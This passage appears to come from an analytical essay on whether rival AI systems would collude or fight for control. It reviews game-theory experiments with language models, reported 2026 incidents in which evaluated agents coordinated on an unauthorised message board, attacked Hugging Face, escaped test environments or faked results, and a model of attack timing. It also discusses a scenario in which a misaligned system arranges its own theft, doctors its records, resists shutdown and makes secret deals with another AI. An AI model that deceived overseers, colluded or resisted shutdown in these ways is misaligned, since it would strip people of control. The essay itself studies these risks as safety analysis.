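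The last round is especially relevant to a takeover, because the other player can't punish a defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. A partner that behaved this way would keep a deal only while the other side could retaliate, which it could no longer do after a successful takeover. Three of Anthropic's strongest models still cooperated 56 to 59 per cent of the time in the final round, whereas people in such games usually cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time. The Claude models may value fairness for its own sake, or they may not have worked out that they could defect in the last round without being punished. Affonso's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and a few points in a game are a much smaller temptation than control of the world.

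Bargaining went more smoothly. In the *Nash demand game*, two players each name the share they want, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than the whole. When models played each other, they mostly demanded between 32 and 51 per cent, so nearly all pairs could have made a deal. Uncooperative models demanded no more than cooperative ones. This slightly eases the fear that separately trained systems would have incompatible ideas of fairness. But the result may not carry over to systems of unequal strength, which lack the obvious fair split that equal players have.

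Models may cooperate more with one another when they compete with outsiders. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested three small open models in prisoner's dilemmas. Two of them, Qwen3 and Phi4, cooperated more when the rounds were repeated and their group was also competing with another group. If stronger systems behave the same way, a common opponent could lead rival systems to cooperate, and people who try to restrain several systems at once might become that opponent.

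A model that cheats its partners would at least be unlikely to keep a pact with them, and GPT-5 Nano defected almost every time. But it might still not tell people about the pact. The games didn't test this, because defecting meant taking points from another player, and no player could report anything to a human.

### Rivals in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of hostile nuclear powers in a game that, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, let them threaten and lie to each other. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in all. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Then, without seeing the other's choice, each announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announced intention. The options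 ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The models announced peaceful intentions while preparing to attack, and in their written reasoning they discussed how the opponent would interpret these announcements. They sometimes reduced the violence, but no model ever made a concession or withdrew, even when it was losing badly. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when each side found the other credible. This complicates the hope that AI systems could avoid war by making their commitments believable, since believable threats can also start one.

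Time limits changed the models' behaviour sharply. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its open-ended games but only two of its six games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of its eight games with a deadline. It seemed passive when it could wait, but was willing to use nuclear weapons on a large scale as defeat approached. A misaligned system also faces a deadline if it expects its developer to replace it soon, so tests without one may overstate how patient it would be.

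These results are better evidence of how models fight than of whether they would choose to. Payne cast the models as enemies in a crisis, and every game ended with a winner. Misaligned systems at two companies would not have been told that they were at war, and they would have other choices, such as making a secret agreement or quietly obeying their developers. The sample is also small, at a dozen games per model against rivals.

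### The incidents of 2026

The largest known case of AI agents working together against people's wishes involved only one developer. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they shared a message board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

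Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least two OpenAI models took part. It adds that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

The attack shows that a large group of agents can organise itself without being told to, which is part of what collusion requires. It is much weaker evidence that rival systems would do so. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. An agent that learned something about the scoring could share it with all the others without losing it, so the agents had nothing to divide and little reason to betray each other. By contrast, if two companies' systems seized the world's data centres together, they would have to divide them.

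Some agents declined to take part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, quotes one that did so after judging another agent's conduct malicious. But declining doesn't limit what the other agents do.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company concluded only on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1 per cent chance of alerting the company, the chance that none would do so was about 6 in a million. The agents may have had no good way to reach a person, and their choices were probably far from independent, since most were copies of the same model.

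Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also made unauthorised intrusions during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol, but these counts can't be used to rank the two models unless both had similar opportunities to take such actions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Several companies can evidently lose control of their agents within the same few months. Most of these lapses were limited, however, and an agent can break rules to finish a task without wanting power.

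Outside experiments, no public account seems to describe one developer's system helping a rival's system escape control or warning people about it. The closest evidence is the labelling test by Lynch and colleagues, in which rival companies' models mostly reported a Claude model's refusals accurately and Claude models usually did not. The Claude models may have been loyal to their own family, or they may have agreed with the refusals because they were trained to hold similar values.

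The lack of real cases is weak evidence in either direction, because rival companies' most capable agents have had few chances to observe each other closely. Developers mostly test their systems separately, as Hammond and colleagues point out, and they investigate their own incidents. A more direct experiment would place two companies' models in the same simulated workplace and let one find proof that the other was deceiving its developer. Researchers could then vary the rewards for staying silent, offered by the deceptive model, and for reporting the deception, offered by people.

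## One winner or several: causal models and written scenarios

Tests on current models can't show how a struggle for control would end, because no current model could win one. *The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, uses a causal model to study the question, and AI Futures Project uses a written scenario. The causal model isolates a few quantities and omits almost everything else, including bargaining. The scenario can include governments, hackers and treaties, but it follows only one of many possible paths.

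### Attack time, defence time and lag

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the first system able to take power will want to disable any later system that could stop it, and that later systems will want to protect themselves. Three quantities decide the outcome: the time *A* that an attack takes to plan and carry out, the time *D* that a defence takes, and the lag *L* between the first system and the second. A successful attack disables the rival for good, and a finished defence protects it from every later attack. The first system therefore ends up alone if

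A < L + D

Suppose that a leader has two followers one month behind and a third six months behind, as in the AI Futures scenario, and that an attack takes 45 days and a defence 10. The leader can strike on day 45. The two close followers start their defences on day 30 and finish on day 40, so both survive. The distant follower would not finish until day 190, so the attack disables it and three powers remain. If a defence took 20 days, the close followers would not finish until day 50, after the attack, and the leader would be the only power left.

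With the ten-day defence, the leader wins alone if its lead is longer than 35 days. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in September 2026, about 1.7 months on Epoch's index, would have been enough. But if defending takes longer than attacking, the first system wins even with a lead of one day.

The model assumes that every system needs the same amount of time before it can attack or defend at all, so this time does not affect the result. Bostrom thought the pace of progress during this period mattered. He imagined a project that takes nine months to reach a turning point and then only three more to reach strong superintelligence. With a six-month lead, it finishes three months before its rival reaches the turning point, which he considered decisive. With a one-month lead, the rival reaches the turning point two months before the leader finishes. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, only timing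 matters, so a far more capable attacker has no better chance against a finished defence than a slightly more capable one. They acknowledge that a model in which relative strength affects the odds might be more realistic.

Nobody knows the three times, so the model can also use probabilities. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, an attack takes about 30 days (standard deviation 3 days), a defence about 3 days (standard deviation 1 day) and the lag is about 15 days (standard deviation 3 days). The chance of a single winner is then about 0.3 per cent. It would be 13 per cent with a lag of 22 days and 87 per cent with a lag of 32. The chance rises this sharply because the example assumes the attack time is known to within a few days. If the standard deviation of the attack time were 20 days, the same ten extra days of lag would raise the chance only from 40 to 60 per cent.

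The two philosophers hope for several powers, but a single winner is more likely in their model. That outcome is certain if either the defence or the lag takes longer than an attack. They provisionally consider both conditions fairly likely, partly because an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed.

A leader that could win might still choose not to attack. In Carlsmith's comparison, a leader values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and its own destruction at 0. If a failed attack would destroy it, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 60 per cent. If failure would only reduce its trade and leave it at 55, a chance just above 11 per cent is enough. Making failed attacks worse for the attacker is therefore one way to keep several powers in existence.

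Doubt about who is ahead also discourages attacks. In the case with a 20-day defence, the leader wins, but a follower one month behind would fail, because its attack would succeed only if *A* + *L* (75 days) were less than *D* (20 days). A system that thinks it is equally likely to be either therefore has a 50 per cent chance of success, which is too low to justify an attack if failure means destruction. Small leads make such doubt more likely.

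This is the opposite of Fearon's argument that uncertainty about strength causes wars by undermining bargains between rivals. The systems in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model can't make deals, so uncertainty only makes them less confident of winning. The model could therefore be misleading about the effect of secrecy if real systems were able to negotiate.

Additional rivals make a single winner less likely, because the leader has to defeat each of them in time and may have to divide its resources between several attacks.

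### Would people be safer with several powers?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned. If many systems survive, about a tenth will be aligned and can defend human interests. Even if few are aligned, people might gain some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

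The first argument depends on how many systems survive. With three independent survivors, the chance that at least one is aligned is 27 per cent, but a common cause of misalignment could bring it down to 10 per cent. Close races at the frontier involve only a few developers, so all the survivors could easily be misaligned. In that case only the coalition argument is left, and Ruthenis's colonial powers show how it could fail.

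An aligned system that survives must also be strong enough to protect people. With three independent systems, several powers are better for people than one only if having an aligned system among them protects people at least 37 per cent of the time (0.10 divided by 0.27).

Under this model, the systems that survive a close race may be aligned less often than those that entered it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that alignment may put a system at a slight disadvantage. In the case with a ten-day defence, a follower one month behind is safe on day 40. If it spends two more weeks on alignment, it finishes its defence on day 54, nine days after the attack.

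Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that people could become a "civilian casualty" of long wars between AI systems, even if many of the systems were aligned. Suppose that three independent systems survive, each with a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, and that having at least one aligned system protects people half the time. Without a war, people then have a 13.6 per cent chance of a good outcome, compared with 10 per cent under a single winner. A 26 per cent chance of a war that kills everyone would cancel the advantage.

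People are much easier to harm by accident than machines. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point out that people need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complex food, whereas machines can work under the sea, in space and on Mars. Their point is about any AI that transforms the Earth in ways people can't stop, but it also applies to war between AI systems. Two systems could fight in ways that ruined the atmosphere or the food supply without endangering themselves, so the damage that deters human governments might not deter them.

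The claim about safety also applies only if dangerous systems exist. More developers would mean shorter lags and probably more surviving powers, but would also make it harder to agree not to build dangerous systems, or to find and disable them. More varied systems would be harder to align by a single method. For these reasons, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't conclude that the world should have more developers.

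A forum post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, takes a nearly opposite view of how the number of systems affects risk. Its author thinks people could survive several superintelligences under human control if there were only a handful, in the hands of a few governments. The two positions concern different dangers. If developers can't control their systems, each additional system is another chance that one is aligned, but if they can, it mostly adds another person or government able to misuse one.

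### Harm from systems that obey their owners

Several aligned systems might harm people even without a war. Critch and Krueger argue that once one person can safely delegate work to one powerful AI system, others will want to share control of it, buy copies or build their own. Soon many owners would have many systems, each designed to serve one owner, and the developers may never have studied how the systems would affect each other.

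The best-developed example is economic. Idealistic founders, perhaps hoping to make finance or manufacturing more efficient, set up companies run entirely by AI systems. These companies outcompete those run by people and spread into mining, oil and forestry. Eventually they can supply each other with everything they need. People then have nothing to sell that the companies want, so they lose their influence over the companies. The companies could make the Earth uninhabitable by polluting it or consuming its resources, even though no developer built a system meant to take power and nobody is responsible for the economy as a whole.

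Critch and Krueger compare this with the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which happened because competing investors' trading programs reacted to each other. They also compare it with the First World War, when generals used machine guns and poison gas before they had learned how to fight with them.

Critch and Krueger also offer the optimistic reply that people have often managed shared dangers without special technology. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. A loose community of engineers with no formal hierarchy developed the internet's basic rules. Critch and Krueger don't decide between this view and the pessimistic one, but argue that people should prepare for the worse case. Fourteen years is also much longer than the leads between AI developers.

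Another objection is that a system that truly served its owner would warn that the economy was heading for disaster and help negotiate a way out. The objection is serious because bad advice and slow negotiation are among the reasons human institutions fail, but good advice doesn't remove the incentive to compete. Critch and Krueger compare AI developers to countries that keep emitting carbon for local economic reasons even though the combined effect is dangerous. An owner who follows a system's advice to show restraint may still lose to one who ignores the same advice, unless the systems can also enforce an agreement between their owners.

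The economic example also requires owners to give up so much control that they can't take it back. Shareholders could intervene while they still owned the companies, and governments could while they still wrote the laws. The danger is greatest if the change happens faster than they can respond, or if each country fears that intervening alone would leave it behind.

### The scenario step by step

The scenario published by AI Futures Project in 2026 changes the group's earlier story, *AI 2027*, in two main ways. First, NeuroMorph and Elaris are close behind OpenBrain, which dominates the American industry in *AI 2027*. Second, OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, resists being shut down, whereas in the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down without a fight. The author also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, that the American government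 reacts somewhat more competently and that AI systems are more persuasive.

By September 2027, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human and is secretly trying to give its successors its own goals. It expects OpenBrain to find out. If it copied itself out of the company, it would have few computers and no allies, so it lets Chinese hackers steal it instead. DeepCent then has its own system, Deep-1, study the stolen copy. Deep-1, which already runs much of the company, is misaligned too. The two systems secretly combine, and Agent-4's insights turn Deep-1 into the much stronger Deep-2.

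In October a whistleblower gives the press a memo about Agent-4's behaviour. NeuroMorph and Elaris merge and continue with Elaris's model, Elara-3. The President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to evaluate each other. For a week, isolated copies of the two systems run hundreds of tests, search each other's memories and watch each other at work. Agent-4 has doctored its records, so the results are ambiguous. The official report concludes that a misaligned system this capable could probably resist retraining. The President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down because it is more likely than not misaligned.

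DeepCent also freezes its copies, but Agent-4 has already sent itself to data centres elsewhere. In November, Agent-4 publishes its weights and contacts dozens of governments, claiming that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. The US government offers 15 per cent of the country's AI computing power to governments that accept inspections. More than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and begin to use Agent-4. Meanwhile, the President makes OpenBrain sell most of its computing power to Elaris, which spends a fifth of its own computing power on safety.

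Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have a 10 per cent chance of taking over. Waiting would lower that chance, because Elara-3 has more computing power and will soon overtake them, so they try to push countries into war. In December Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone force but goes no further.

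The two misaligned systems then offer Elara-3 a deal. Elara-3 can do as it likes with the Earth, and the three systems will divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 will get 50 per cent, Agent-4 will get 25 per cent, and Elara-3 will look after the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports the offer to the White House, which accepts. The other governments learn only about an accompanying arms-control treaty.

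To enforce the treaty and the secret deal, the three systems design a new AI, Consensus-1, which has to run on most of the world's AI chips. Making suitable chips takes nearly a year. In the meantime, countries shut down about 90 per cent of their AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 is running on most AI chips. People later settle other galaxies under a world government led by the United States, but three-quarters of space is permanently out of their reach.

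### Which turns depend on the small lead?

The author describes the close race and Agent-4's resistance as the story's two main variables, but several turns also need something else.

| Turn in the story | Contribution of the small lead | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| An aligned alternative to Agent-4 exists | Other American companies are close to the frontier | Alignment is easy enough for Elaris to succeed |
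| Agent-4 reaches China | Almost none, since DeepCent trails by six months | Agent-4 resists shutdown and arranges its own theft |
| Two misaligned systems become allies | Little, since the theft closes the gap | Deep-1 is also misaligned, and neither can win alone |
| The United States shuts down Agent-4 | Elara-3 is good enough to test it and replace it | The government acts on uncertain evidence |
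| Neither side can safely fight to the end | American systems remain competitive | Agent-4 gains host countries, and Elaris gains OpenBrain's computers |
| The weaker side gets most of space | None | Elara-3 fears war much more than its rivals do |

The alliance between misaligned systems is the part of the scenario most relevant to collusion, but it depends surprisingly little on the one-month lead. It would also work if one American company dominated, provided that China could steal that company's system. The small lead matters more for the American response. If Elaris had been a year behind, Elara-3 could hardly have examined Agent-4, and the country would have lost far more by shutting Agent-4 down.

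The favourable outcome depends heavily on Elara-3 being aligned. The AI Futures Project scenario's author reports being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team and says this partly explains why Elaris succeeds. If Elara-3 were also misaligned, the small lead would have added another party to the bargain without protecting people, and the three systems could divide the whole universe among themselves and leave people nothing.

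The deal's terms are also peculiar. If all three systems valued space in proportion to its size, a side with a 10 per cent chance of winning could expect about a tenth of it, plus whatever its opponent would give up to avoid a war. Here that side gets 75 per cent, so avoiding the war must be worth about 65 per cent of space to Elara-3. The author explains that Elara-3 cares about the deaths a war would cause and prefers a small certain share to a gamble, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 would risk destruction for a chance at everything. Alignment therefore weakens Elara-3's bargaining position. A government that expected this could try to commit to refusing such terms, at the risk of the war it wants to avoid.

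The author thinks a close race has three main effects. First, companies develop systems faster and less carefully, because none wants to fall behind. Second, they release them to the public earlier, because they need income and investors. Third, there is a greater variety of powerful systems.

Racing makes a catastrophe more likely, but the scenario's author gave this effect little weight because OpenBrain already spends only 3 per cent of its computing power on alignment in *AI 2027*. The scenario therefore hardly explores the danger studied in most race models. If competition had also made Elaris cut its safety work, Elara-3 might not have been aligned.

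The author thinks earlier release probably helps because it shows people what AI can do. In the story, unemployment and the hospital deaths prepare the public to take the leaked memo seriously. One reader commented under the scenario that people would forget four deaths within days and that it might take about 10,000 to change policy. The events of 2026 suggest another complication, which is that companies may sell ordinary abilities early while withholding the ones people most need to know about, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. But an accident inside a company can still alert people to the danger, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

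The author is unsure about the effect of greater variety, because it makes both aligned and misaligned systems more likely. Aligned systems can tell the truth and may win human support, including access to more computers. Misaligned ones can break laws, cause harm and act without permission. In the story, Agent-4 helps criminals so that governments will need its help fighting crime, which Elara-3 would not do. Human support eventually lets Elara-3 overtake its rivals, but only because the United States has far more computing power than they do.

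### The endings of *AI 2027* and the war games

*AI 2027* has a Race ending, in which Consensus-1 kills almost everyone, and a more hopeful Slowdown ending. The 2026 scenario ends much like the Slowdown ending, which surprised its author. The author first tried an ending without Consensus-1 and then one where it protected many nations' interests, but both ran into problems. The author, who borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, doesn't know whether this reveals something about the world or only a lack of imagination.

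A system called Consensus-1 ends the human race in the Race ending but keeps the peace in the 2026 scenario. The outcomes differ because no aligned system helps design it in the Race ending, while Elara-3 does in the 2026 scenario.

These stories can't show how much of the difference comes from the size of the lead. To isolate its effect, an author would need at least four versions, combining a large or small lead with a system that does or doesn't resist shutdown. The Slowdown ending has a large domestic lead and no resistance, and the 2026 scenario has a small lead and resistance. The other two combinations are missing, and the 2026 scenario also changes how easy alignment is and how well the government responds.

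Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, called the Slowdown ending flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". He liked the new scenario's account of how two misaligned systems might cooperate, but found its sequence of upheaval followed by a grand treaty a bit too fast and optimistic. He suggested that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or that a third world war might actually have happened. He still takes the sequence seriously because similar things happen "quite often" in the war games his group runs.

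Unlike a story by one author, a war game has players who make their own choices and can surprise the organisers. They can also play the same starting position several times. But "quite often" is an impression, and AI Futures Project gives no count alongside it of games that ended in a treaty, a war or a takeover. Even a count would depend on who played and on the rules. If the organisers decide that a treaty is enforceable, players will sign more treaties.

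A detailed story is also improbable as a whole even when each step is plausible. If it has eight steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the full sequence has a 17 per cent chance. The author finds it hard to say whether the final deal would hold or collapse into world war, and followed the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. The scenario is useful for finding possibilities that simpler models omit, such as a misaligned system that recruits governments or arranges its own theft, but it is poor evidence of how often they would happen.

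### From several powers to one

The most direct route to a single winner is conquest. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, a forum post about rivalry between states, considers it implausible that several groups could each hold a decisive strategic advantage at different times without one of them using it to secure its position. First place on Epoch's index has changed often, but none of the leaders could have stopped its rivals for good. These changes may end if a lead ever becomes decisive.

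Conquest may be harder than *The Polarity Problem* suggests if the defender has nuclear weapons. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of how states might deter a rival from using superintelligence, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. A country can keep its nuclear command systems off every outside network, and an attacker would have to disable the whole arsenal before the country noticed. In the 2026 scenario, neither misaligned system has managed to break into any nation's nuclear command. Nuclear deterrence protects a rival AI only if a nuclear state is willing to fight for it, as China might be for Deep-2. A misaligned system fleeing its own developer would not have this protection.

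Powers can also merge. In the scenario, three American companies become one within about two months, and Agent-4 and Deep-1 combine in secret. The company mergers concentrate computing power on the most trustworthy system, but they also remove the independent alternative that made it possible to test Agent-4 and do without it. If the government had chosen OpenBrain to survive instead of Elaris, the same merger would have given most of the country's computing power to a less trustworthy system.

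People can share control of an AI system while keeping some separate systems. Critch and Krueger suggest designing AI systems that several companies or governments can direct together, for instance by requiring passwords from all of them or letting each one order a shutdown. A rival with a say in the leading system has less reason to race. But partners can persuade each other to make the same mistake, and a shutdown that any partner can order may stop the system so often that nobody wants to use it.

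The third route is a treaty with an enforcer stronger than any of its members. One power then controls force but several share the benefits, so the outcome can look unipolar or multipolar depending on which matters more. In the scenario, the enforcer's chips take almost a year to make, twelve times as long as the original lead between the American companies. One side could become superintelligent or build a decisive weapon during that year, so the treaty begins by switching off most of the world's AI computing power.

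Consensus-1 must also have the goals its makers intended, and even the three AI systems aren't entirely sure they gave it those goals. They understand the design, but most world leaders approve it without knowing about the secret deal, and in AI Futures Project's scenario Consensus-1 eventually betrays many of them. A government that signed such a treaty would have to verify the goals of a system more capable than those it had already failed to verify.
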